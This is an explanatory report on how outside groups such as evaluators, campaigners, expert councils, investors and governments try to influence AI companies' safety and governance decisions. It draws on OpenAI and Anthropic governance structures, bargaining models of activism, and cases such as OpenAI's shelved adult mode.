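# How outside organisations influence the safety and governance decisions of AI companies

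## Who tries to influence AI companies, and which decisions are at stake?

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX have models of their own. Their executives and directors decide how to test a model, who may use it and what the public learns about its risks. When they decide badly, other people bear much of the harm, so non-profits, institutes that test models, expert councils, campaign groups, investors and public authorities try to influence those decisions. These outside organisations have no formal power to run an AI company, so they have to persuade, help or embarrass the people who do, or make some choices less attractive to them than others.

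### The decisions

Most of what outsiders ask for concerns one of five decisions.

- *Whether and when to release a model.* In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, then its newest model, over security concerns. OpenAI planned to start with a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.
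- *Which safeguards the model carries.* Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model or coming to harm through it, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a written agreement with the state's chief law officer, OpenAI promised to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers.
- *What the safety framework contains.* A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers much the same ground. They have since promised to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported.
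- *What the company discloses.* OpenAI has to publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose, set out what the first report should contain if the public and the attorneys general are to judge that progress.
- *Who owns and controls the company.* OpenAI began as a non-profit, and when it restructured in October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated terms that left the non-profit in control.

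The White House accord is voluntary. President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interpreted the accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the big developers. A voluntary accord leaves many decisions to whoever holds authority inside each company.

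### Who formally decides

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* starts from the default corporate structure, in which the board of directors chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages the staff. Investors usually join the board early. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the normal bargain in a start-up, where a venture capital firm invests in return for board seats and preferred shares, which carry privileges that common shares lack. Investors who control the board can hire and fire senior managers and approve the budget. OpenAI and Anthropic both departed from this pattern because their founders worried that profit would take priority over safety. Both have changed their structures since 2025, so older descriptions of them are out of date.

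At OpenAI, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the business, OpenAI Group. The business is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed the foundation held 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The foundation's stake is too small to give it control, which comes instead from special voting rights. It alone appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, though Not For Private Gain points out that this right is not exclusive.

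The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, this committee can halt a release even when the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds, and the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that releases ordinarily start with an internal advisory group, which assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in Altman's place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee's power to halt a release therefore matters only if someone chooses to use it, and most of the people best placed to do so also help govern the company. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a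 critical assessment that campaigners published a year after the restructuring. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Both attend the company's board as non-voting observers.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no parent foundation, and it has traded on the stock market since November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one of them. The trust has five seats for people with no financial stake in Anthropic, who can use the share to elect and remove four of the seven directors. In 2024 the trust elected only one of five directors, according to TIME. The seven co-founders hold the other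 share through a jointly owned company, and it carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining three directors.

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9 per cent of the vote among themselves, however many shares they buy, while Amazon and Google hold a class of stock that has no vote except where the law requires one. The founders' control weakens in two situations. If most of them cannot agree how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, and they lose their share of the vote entirely once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

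It is harder to establish how much the trust can do with its four directors. The trust picks directors but runs nothing itself, and Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the directors it chooses owe the same duties to stockholders as any others. Israel also knew of no way for the public to sue the board for neglecting its public mission. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Outsiders care most about the decision to release a dangerous model, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the prospectus seemed to contain no explicit rule requiring that decision to go to the board.

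A decision made with formal authority can also be reversed under pressure. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Investors objected, and nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Fan and Nguyen recount that within five days Altman was chief executive again under a new board. The directors had the right to fire him, but they could not uphold the decision against investors and employees whose money and labour the company needed. Outsiders therefore need to know who can reverse a decision as well as who has the authority to make it.

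### Five roles for outsiders

There are many ways to influence these people. One forum post lists fifteen "levers" on AI companies, including suing them, insuring them, selling them chips, setting social expectations for their staff and taking a job there. Its author says the list came from one day's thought and does not analyse how effective any lever is, so it is useful only as an overview of the options. Some of the levers belong to employees and rival companies. The rest fit reasonably well into five roles, based on what the outsider brings.

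An adviser offers evidence and arguments, which the company may ignore. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor, advised Anthropic as an outside consultant when it was first designing its governance. Some companies consult a standing group of experts, usually called an advisory council, whose advice they may also ignore.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, tests models for dangerous abilities, ideally before release. It needs the developer's permission to do that. In September 2026, Kelly relayed reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give the institute its new models (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

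Partners in writing standards help draft the rules that companies then adopt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, has written a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Some of these partners are more independent of AI companies than others. The Frontier Model Forum also works on shared safety practices, but AI companies fund and lead it.

Campaigners put public pressure on AI companies by publishing grades, letters and demands. They hope that a company that ignores them will lose customers, staff or political goodwill. The *OpenAI Report Card* is a small example.

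Finally, some outsiders have legal or financial power over a company, though they do not run it. An attorney general can go to court or attach conditions to a deal, an investor can withhold money, and a large customer can buy elsewhere.

One organisation can fill several roles. The White House asked OpenAI to restrict a model, and three months later, in September 2026, it wrote standards with the companies. Both were formally requests. OpenAI probably took the first more seriously than it would have taken a professor's advice, because a government can do more to a company than make requests.

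### Evaluations and audits

News reports often use "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably, but the difference affects what an outsider can find out. In a third-party evaluation, people outside the company test a model, or review the company's evidence about it, and report what they find. Suppose an institute gives a model fifty hacking tasks and the model completes thirty. The result shows what the model can do, but not whether thirty is too many or whether the company has broken a promise.

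An audit checks whether a company met stated criteria and ends in a formal conclusion. If a safety framework commits the company to run certain tests before release and to add certain safeguards above a given score, the auditor checks the records, may repeat some of the tests, and concludes whether the company complied. A company that has kept every commitment can pass its audit even if an evaluator finds alarming abilities in its model. If the framework is weak, the company can pass while selling a dangerous model.

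Most outside checks of AI models so far have been evaluations. The accord's six signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before the deadline for their own minimum internal standards.

### What would have happened anyway

Outside groups tend to report their influence as a list of things they asked for and the company then did. Such a list will usually overstate their influence, which is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without them. If a campaign makes ten demands and the company meets six, but had already planned four of those six, the campaign changed two decisions. Groups also have good reason to choose demands that a company is close to granting, since those are the ones they can win. The company, in turn, loses nothing by letting a partner take credit for a choice it had already made.

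Some of the promises in OpenAI's agreement with California restate existing practice. OpenAI promises to "continue" its measures concerning teenagers, and the agreement describes the safety committee's power to halt a release as one the committee already has and will keep. The agreement also adds a requirement that OpenAI's non-profit give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. This makes that authority harder to weaken quietly, so the arrangement is likely to last longer, a benefit that a count of concessions would miss.

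The influences on Christiano's appointment are harder to separate. The agreement required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who served only on the foundation's board, so someone had to fill that role by late October 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices, and describes it as closer to public relations than to good governance. That may be right, but the uproar could have affected only who got the seat and, by a few weeks, when they were appointed.

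Other decisions lack even a deadline to compare against. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay its newest model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Any group that had been calling for slower releases could claim the delay as a success. Checking that claim would require knowing what Anthropic had planned before the group spoke up, and companies seldom publish their discarded plans.

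Outsiders can sometimes compare a company's original plan with its final decision. OpenAI had made its original restructuring proposal public, which allowed the Not For Private Gain coalition to compare it with the final terms. But that comparison can't show how much of the change was due to the coalition, the two attorneys general or OpenAI's own second thoughts.

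## What gives an outsider leverage over a company?

Outsiders seldom see the plans a company discards, but they can work out what might lead it to discard one. The simplest account treats the company as a single decision-maker that compares the cost of agreeing to a demand with the cost of refusing it. The company accepts when

C < pH + B

C is the cost of complying, including any business lost to rivals as a result. H is the size of the penalty that may follow a refusal, such as a fine or a cancelled contract, and p is the chance that refusing leads to it. B is what the company gains by cooperating, such as information about its own product, credibility with customers or goodwill from officials. An outsider has leverage if it can change these quantities enough to reverse the company's decision.

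*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) models how campaigners choose targets and how firms respond. In the model, a campaigner makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer with a demand, a reward for meeting it and a harm for refusing. The firm concedes if the profit it would lose by doing so is no larger than the reward and the harm combined.

In the basic version the harm is certain to follow a refusal. Baron and Diermeier also consider a campaigner who may fail to raise the money for either the threat or the promise, and they then discount both by the chance of success. The inequality above discounts only the penalty, on the assumption that a company starts to benefit from cooperation as soon as it cooperates. (Their own p stands for something else, the chance that the firm is willing to give in at all.)

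### A worked example

Suppose an outside group asks an AI company to delay a model for further testing, and threatens to publish a critical report if the company refuses. All figures here are invented, and B is zero. The delay would cost $40 million. The report has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $200 million loss, so the expected loss is $20 million. That is less than the cost of the delay, so the company refuses. The table shows how the company's decision changes with the circumstances.

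| Demand | Cost of complying | Chance of a $200 million loss | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the model | $40 million | 10% | $20 million | Refuse |
| Delay the model, with a regulator taking an interest | $40 million | 30% | $60 million | Accept |
| Publish a summary of the tests | $5 million | 10% | $20 million | Accept |
| Delay the model, with rivals delaying too | $10 million | 10% | $20 million | Accept |

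Cooperation could also change the company's decision without any new threat. If the extra testing were likely to save the company $25 million in repairs after release, B would be $25 million and the right-hand side would total $45 million. The company would then accept the original delay at a 10 per cent chance of the penalty.

A threatened penalty influences a company only to the extent that complying makes the penalty less likely. Suppose the regulator's interest means the company has a 30 per cent chance of the loss if it refuses, but a 15 per cent chance even if it complies, because critics would probably attack it anyway. The delay then reduces the risk by only 15 percentage points, worth $30 million, so the company refuses.

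Baron and Diermeier treat this as a problem of commitment. A campaigner who has won one concession has a reason to come back for another, and a firm that expects this gains nothing by moving first. A group's threats are more effective if it has a reputation for leaving cooperative firms alone, but it cannot promise that other groups will do the same. After Starbucks came to terms with moderate campaigners, more radical ones targeted it. When the Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group, settled a dispute over lending with the bank Citigroup, the two tried to solve the problem with a "no surprises" arrangement. The group would warn the bank before criticising it, and the bank would give warning before departing from its environmental policies.

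### What the inequality predicts

Cheap concessions should be common. Facing a possible loss of $200 million, the company in the example will publish its test summary if the chance of the penalty is above 2.5 per cent, but it will agree to a delay, taken by itself, only if that chance is above 20 per cent. OpenAI conceded very little when it promised California that it would continue its existing work on risks to teenagers. Political scientists have used similar reasoning to study much harder fights. In *The Calculus of Compromise*, Luders (2012) found that whether local civil rights campaigns in the American South won anything against hostile white opinion depended on the size of two costs, the cost of conceding and the cost of the disruption the movement caused, both for the targets and for third parties.

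A company makes costly concessions only if it believes an outsider will penalise it for refusing, and making that threat credible takes money and time. Baron and Diermeier report that the Rainforest Action Network expected a campaign to take three to five years and cost $1 million a year. Its annual budget was between $2 million and $2.5 million, so it planned no more than three campaigns at once. It also spent eight years campaigning against two Mitsubishi companies, even though significant change looked unlikely early on. The length of that campaign showed later targets that the group was patient, so its value went beyond any change at Mitsubishi.

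The company can also spend money to lower p, the chance that a campaign succeeds. In a second version of the model, p is θh / (θh + f), where h is the harm the campaign threatens, θ measures public sympathy for the cause and f is the company's effort in fighting back. The campaign is certain to succeed if the company makes no effort, and its chance falls to one half when f equals θh. A company facing an expensive demand may therefore find it cheaper to reassure its customers and staff than to comply.

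The lending campaign gives this picture some support. Citigroup resisted for three years before it gave in. The next two targets were Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase. Bank of America conceded immediately, as one would expect if the first victory had made the threat more believable, but JP Morgan Chase held out for a year. Banking scandals had also damaged the industry's reputation during the campaign, and the banks may have yielded for that reason.

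Demands on a whole industry should be easier to meet than demands on one firm, because part of C is the business a firm loses to rivals that have not complied. Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, understood this, and after conceding he offered to telephone the other two banks and urge them to make similar changes. The campaigners accepted. The White House accord similarly appeals to its six signatories because none has to accept the terms while the other five carry on as before.

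Baron and Diermeier, however, give a reason to target a single firm. Motorists can easily boycott one oil company by buying petrol from another, but boycotting petrol altogether is very hard. When the penalty is lost customers, a demand on every firm reduces the penalty as well as the cost of complying. In the invented example, an industry-wide delay costs each company $10 million. If customers have nowhere better to go and the possible loss drops from $200 million to $80 million, the expected loss at a 10 per cent chance is only $8 million, so the company refuses. The prediction therefore works best for penalties that can fall on all the firms at once, such as those a regulator imposes. Campaigners who rely on customers may do better to target firms one at a time, as the Rainforest Action Network did, asking each new firm to go further than the last.

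Firms that expect a campaign may improve their conduct before anyone targets them. In the model, two identical firms that each want the campaigner to choose the other will keep raising their standards until further improvement would cost more than the campaign. This can produce a bigger change than a campaign against either firm would have. The firms would like to avoid that outcome, so they have a reason to agree on their own common standard. Over 90 per cent of American forest-products firms joined an industry scheme for managing forests, which Baron and Diermeier interpret as a response of this kind. An industry standard can thus be both a real concession and a way of preventing a larger one, and outsiders often find it difficult to tell which matters more.

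Companies that sympathise with a campaign's aims may attract the most demands. The Rainforest Action Network chose Ford over General Motors for its climate campaign, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more. Ford had one prominent brand to attack, and its chairman, Bill Ford, supported environmental causes. Ford also had the worst fuel economy of the American carmakers, so sympathy was not the only consideration. If campaigners choose targets this way, an AI company that advertises its caution should expect more pressure than a rival that dismisses safety concerns. That would give it some incentive to appear stubborn by fighting regulators or shareholders in disputes it might otherwise settle.

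### Threats, rewards and the walk-away option

Most campaigners threaten more than they reward. In Baron and Diermeier's model, this is because a campaigner has to deliver the reward only if the firm concedes and the harm only if it refuses. If the firm is likely to concede, the campaigner will probably never have to carry out the threat. In their numerical illustration, where rewards and harms cost the same to deliver and the firm has an 80 per cent chance of being the kind that gives in, the campaigner's best offer contains a reward a quarter as large as the harm. Rewards also tend to be expensive, since a seal of approval may need constant checking. The firm ends up worse off than if the campaigner had never appeared, which is why Baron and Diermeier compare a campaign to extortion.

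An evaluator has little ability to punish an AI company. It mostly offers knowledge of what the model can do and the credibility of an outside test. How much it can ask for in return depends on what each side would have left if they stopped cooperating.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an evaluation is worth $6 million to a company. The evaluator wants the right to publish its findings without the company's approval, which the company expects to cost it $3 million in embarrassment. With no alternative, the company would gain $3 million overall by accepting. Then a second evaluator offers a slightly worse test, worth $5 million, and will let the company approve whatever it publishes. Losing the first evaluator would now cost the company only $1 million, so it refuses the condition. The first evaluator may have no other way to examine the model before release. If it needs the access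 more than the company needs its evaluation, it will probably drop the condition.

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* analyses a related bargain between an organisation's leaders and its members. The members can leave, at some loss to themselves, and the leaders can prevent this by choosing a policy the members like better. If the members have a say in policy, they get a share of what the two sides jointly gain when they stay. In the evaluator's case, that joint gain is small if the company can easily replace it, so even a share of it gives the evaluator little. Reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would withhold their new models suggest that even a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute can be in this weak position.

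### Borrowing someone else's leverage

In 1999 the management scholar Jeff Frooman proposed that an outsider's methods depend on who needs whose resources. *Stakeholder Influence*, a summary of Frooman's theory for managers, explains that an outsider can either withhold a resource, such as money or labour, or keep supplying it with conditions on its use. The outsider must also choose whether to act directly or through an ally. Withholding requires being able to end the relationship, so outsiders that depend on the firm tend to prefer conditions. If the firm does not depend on the outsider, the outsider needs an ally that the firm does depend on.

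| Who depends on whom | Likely method | Hypothetical example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the company depends on the outsider | Withhold the resource | An investor with other opportunities refuses to provide more money |
| Each depends on the other | Attach conditions | A cloud computing firm sets security terms for a customer it wants to keep |
| Neither depends on the other | Persuade an ally to withhold | A campaign group asks a company's customers to leave |
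| Only the outsider depends on the company | Persuade an ally to attach conditions | An evaluator asks large customers to buy only models that outsiders have tested |

Frooman's main example was a campaign against catching tuna in nets that killed over 100,000 dolphins a year. In January 1988 the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, called for a boycott of StarKist, one of the three largest tuna companies. StarKist depended on shoppers rather than on the institute, so the institute distributed a video of dolphins dying in the nets, which the main television networks broadcast. By 1990, 60 per cent of the public knew about the issue. StarKist and its two largest competitors agreed that year to stop buying tuna caught in this way. StarKist then imposed the condition on its suppliers, who depended on it for sales. This one success does not show whether boycotts usually work this well.

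Outsiders can influence a company through a chain of other groups. *Building Chains and Directing Flows* (Zietsma and Winn, 2008) examines a 24-year conflict over logging in British Columbia, using 69 interviews and about 5,000 newspaper articles. Environmentalists wanted forest companies to stop clearcutting, which means removing every tree from a large area. Their first blockades had little direct effect on the largest company, MacMillan Bloedel, where an executive recalled simply getting an injunction "to stop them cold". But television coverage of the blockades reached people whose opinions mattered more to the company. Zietsma and Winn call these indirect routes influence chains. One might run from the public to shops, and from the shops to the firms that supply them.

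The choice of ally matters because an organisation with power over a company may also have reasons to protect it. British Columbia's government had the legal power to restrict logging, but it also owned 95 per cent of the forest land and collected fees on the timber, so it had strong reasons to protect the industry. A target can also persuade the intermediaries to put pressure on the campaigners instead. MacMillan Bloedel defended clearcutting for years before announcing in 1998 that it would phase out the practice. It then called on other firms to follow because, like Citigroup, it wanted its rivals to accept the same cost.

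*An Empirical Test of Stakeholder Influence Strategies Model* (Tsai, Yeh and colleagues, 2005) tested Frooman's theory against employees' reactions to job cuts at 18 firms in Taiwan. Tsai and colleagues found that dependence alone could not explain the methods employees chose, and concluded that the legitimacy of the firms' actions also mattered. The study was small and concerned employees, so it is limited evidence about outside organisations, but it suggests that people consider what seems acceptable as well as what they could get away with.

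### Leaving or speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman called the two basic responses to an unsatisfactory organisation exit and voice. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere, and voice means trying to change the organisation by complaining or arguing. A later essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1980), describes a situation in which exit achieves very little. If dissatisfied customers keep moving between equally unsatisfactory suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. Users who leave an AI company over its safety practices may do it no lasting harm if it gains a similar number from another company with the same practices.

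Exit can also hurt both sides. Hirschman gives the example of a firm that buys a specialised part from one of a few possible suppliers. Each has spent time and money learning to work with the other and would lose that investment by starting again, so both have a reason to complain before they leave. An evaluator and an AI company that have built secure access and testing tools together are in much the same position. The evaluator may gain influence because it has become harder to replace, but it also becomes more reluctant to leave. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has acknowledged related difficulties in its own working relationships.

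Voice normally takes time and effort that everyone would prefer someone else to spend. Hirschman thought this obstacle was weaker on matters of public interest, where people often find taking part rewarding in itself. Buyers protest about a dangerous car, whereas they simply stop buying a badly designed one. Similarly, in the early 1970s some universities that held shares in large corporations generally tried to change company policy on pollution and racial discrimination before they considered selling. Campaign groups can maintain a threat on modest budgets partly because some of their supporters find the work rewarding.

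### Persuasion and the limits of the calculation

So far the outsider has mostly used pressure, which changes what will happen to a company that refuses. Persuasion changes what people in the company believe or want, and the inequality can account for some of it. Suppose a company thinks its new model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $200 million lawsuit. An evaluator then shows that the real chance is 25 per cent. The expected loss rises from $4 million to $50 million, so a $40 million delay that would prevent the lawsuit becomes worthwhile. The evaluator needs the company to trust its work, but it doesn't need a reputation for carrying out threats because it hasn't made any.

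Persuasion of this kind is most valuable when the company does not know how to do the job well. Hirschman's example is day care, which people began to demand before anyone had clear standards for its quality. Providers learned more from parents who explained what was wrong than from those who quietly withdrew a child, which told them almost nothing. Hirschman expected voice to matter most where "motivation to solve a problem is outrunning understanding". AI safety testing fits that description fairly well, since neither the companies nor their critics can say with much confidence which tests would be enough.

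Other kinds of persuasion are harder to fit into this account. Some managers and employees care about harm to strangers even when the company would never have to pay for it. Baron and Diermeier allow for a firm that refuses every demand on principle, but not for one that accepts a demand because it is right. One company they describe may be an example. When the Rainforest Action Network asked the copy-shop chain Kinko's to stop buying products made from old-growth timber, Kinko's decided that the demand matched its existing environmental policy and quickly agreed. It may have agreed partly because it feared a campaign, and partly because it realised it was breaking its own rules.

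The inequality also assumes that the company has one set of interests. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, the directors, the investors and most of the staff did not all want the same thing, so they did not all stand to lose the same thing. Even in calmer times, a delay may hurt the managers responsible for a release, while the legal department deals with the penalty for refusing to delay. An outsider may achieve more by giving one group a good argument than by making a larger threat against the whole company.

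Finally, H measures the company's loss, which may be much smaller than the harm. If people misuse a model and do $10 billion of damage, but the courts make the developer pay only $200 million, only the $200 million counts toward H. A company also cannot lose more than everything it has, so H stops growing at that point, however large the catastrophe. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of the most serious risks, and companies and their critics often disagree about it. An executive who considers a disaster practically impossible and a critic who puts its probability at one in ten can both reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions about a release. A big enough penalty would make the executive comply even if the critic's estimate were wrong.

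## Do companies follow the advice of outside expert councils?

Outside expert councils rely on persuasion more than most outsiders do, because they cannot fine a company or take their business elsewhere, and the company has usually picked their members. Companies do accept their advice on how to build a feature, but have been much less willing to accept advice not to build it at all. The clearest recent example is OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations.

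### OpenAI's council and the erotic chat mode

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. It had eight members from psychology, psychiatry and the study of how people use computers, as Becker's Behavioral Health reported in *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally that year. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company would meet them regularly to discuss how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations, but would remain responsible for its own decisions. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) relayed the news site Ars Technica's complaint that the council had no suicide prevention specialist, although a court case had linked ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide.

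Hours after the announcement, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would soon allow "erotica for verified adults". He said OpenAI could now relax its restrictions because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", as quoted by Futurism. The post surprised OpenAI's staff. The council had first met only the week before, so it had little chance to influence the plan before it became public. When the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the feature to R-rated films, according to Fortune (2025).

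OpenAI missed its December launch date and moved the feature to early 2026. In January it briefed the council, whose members all reportedly objected. They argued that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to access the feature. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it meant to go ahead.

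The public knows about this meeting through a Wall Street Journal report from mid-March, which other outlets summarised. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes unanimous objections. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* opens by describing a unanimous vote, but its fuller account also describes unanimous objections, so the council may never have voted formally.

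By the time the Journal's story appeared, OpenAI had delayed the feature again. It said in early March that it wanted to focus on work "that is a higher priority for more users", such as improving the model's intelligence and personality. In the same statement, which Tom's Guide quoted in *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, OpenAI reaffirmed the principle of "treating adults like adults". On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the plan on hold indefinitely, and the company confirmed this the next day. OpenAI told the newspaper that it first wanted to study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments.

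The feature was still on hold six months later. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reported in September that OpenAI had set no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. OpenAI has not dropped the idea, so the council's members have so far seen the feature postponed but no change of policy.

### What stopped the launch?

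OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months after the council objected, so the advice alone was not enough to stop the work. Several other things went wrong during that time.

The age check was unreliable. OpenAI estimates a user's age from behaviour, and at one point its system mistook minors for adults about 12 per cent of the time. Roughly 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could have let in about 12 million of them. (Some later reports give an error rate of about 10 per cent, but for users in general, not just minors.) OpenAI told the Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The council had also warned that minors would get in, and the tests measured how often the system mistook them for adults.

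OpenAI also had a technical problem. Its engineers had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content, and when they added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

Some employees worried about compulsive use and doubted that the product served OpenAI's mission. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost her job soon after raising concerns about the plan. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and involved an allegation of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false", TechRadar reported.

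Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for what they considered a "relatively small upside". Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reported that they were alarmed because Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, had recently generated sexual images of children. The Next Web judged that the investors' objection may have been the decisive one.

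Product priorities probably mattered at least as much as the expert council's advice. In the same week, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, which used a lot of computing power for the revenue it earned. No reporting attributes that decision to the council. OpenAI was therefore already dropping side projects for commercial reasons, and an erotic chatbot with technical problems and little expected revenue was an obvious candidate.

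Accounts of the Financial Times story also give the council a small role. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), which carried a report by the news agency AFP, and Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* name staff and investors as the objectors. The Next Web also names the advisers, but the warning it quotes had already appeared in the Journal's story. That story was published before OpenAI shelved the feature, so it cannot show why OpenAI made that decision.

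There are still two reasons to give the council some credit. The research OpenAI says it wants to do first, on emotional attachment, concerns the harm its advisers had emphasised in January. And the indefinite hold came within about two weeks of the Journal making their warning public. At the time, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. If it had launched the feature and another user had died, the family's lawyers could have quoted the company's own experts. The leak would have made a launch riskier for OpenAI even if nobody there had changed their mind about the psychological risks. Most likely, OpenAI would have postponed the feature without the council, but the council's objections made it harder to revive.

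### Advice the company wanted

The council seems to have had more success with features that OpenAI already intended to build. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI asked future members individually which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their comments changed the tone of its messages to parents.

The council also advised on Trusted Contact, a feature OpenAI previewed in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that February, a month after the dispute over erotica. An adult user can name a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert if the user appears to be at serious risk of self-harm. Automated systems flag the conversation, trained staff review it, and the contact receives a short notice without a transcript. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) credits the council alongside a network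 of more than 260 doctors and the American Psychological Association, and quotes council member Munmun De Choudhury praising the feature. Because so many advisers were involved, an outsider can't tell what the council changed.

In August 2026 OpenAI went further for teenagers, barring ChatGPT from using romantic language with them or encouraging emotional dependence. These rules address the danger the council had raised about adults, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) mentions guidance from experts without naming the council.

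By June 2026 OpenAI's web page listed six council members, down from eight, with no explanation for the change. Becker's Behavioral Health had named Stanford and Oxford among the members' institutions at the launch, but neither appears on the later list. The departures may have been unrelated to the erotic mode.

### Google, Axon and Meta

Google's external council failed before it could give advice. In March 2019 the company named eight people to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year and discuss subjects such as facial recognition. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, head of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, little more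 than a week after announcing it, and has not revived it. The case shows that a company can lose a council by choosing members its staff will not accept, but it is not evidence of whether Google would have listened to the council.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more serious working relationship with its AI ethics board. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was too unreliable, and Axon agreed to hold off. This was a fairly small concession, since Axon had no such product on sale. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop such drones for schools, although board members had asked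 the company not to announce it.

Nine of the twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project as they left. The plan had also drawn heavy public criticism, so the resignations may not have been the only cause. Axon later set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. It followed the earlier advice on facial recognition only for a time, though it had never promised to avoid the technology permanently. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces.

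Meta's Oversight Board has binding authority only over individual posts. Since 2020, it has heard cases about whether posts should stay on Facebook or Instagram, and Meta must carry out its rulings unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies. Meta may reject these recommendations but must reply publicly within 60 days.

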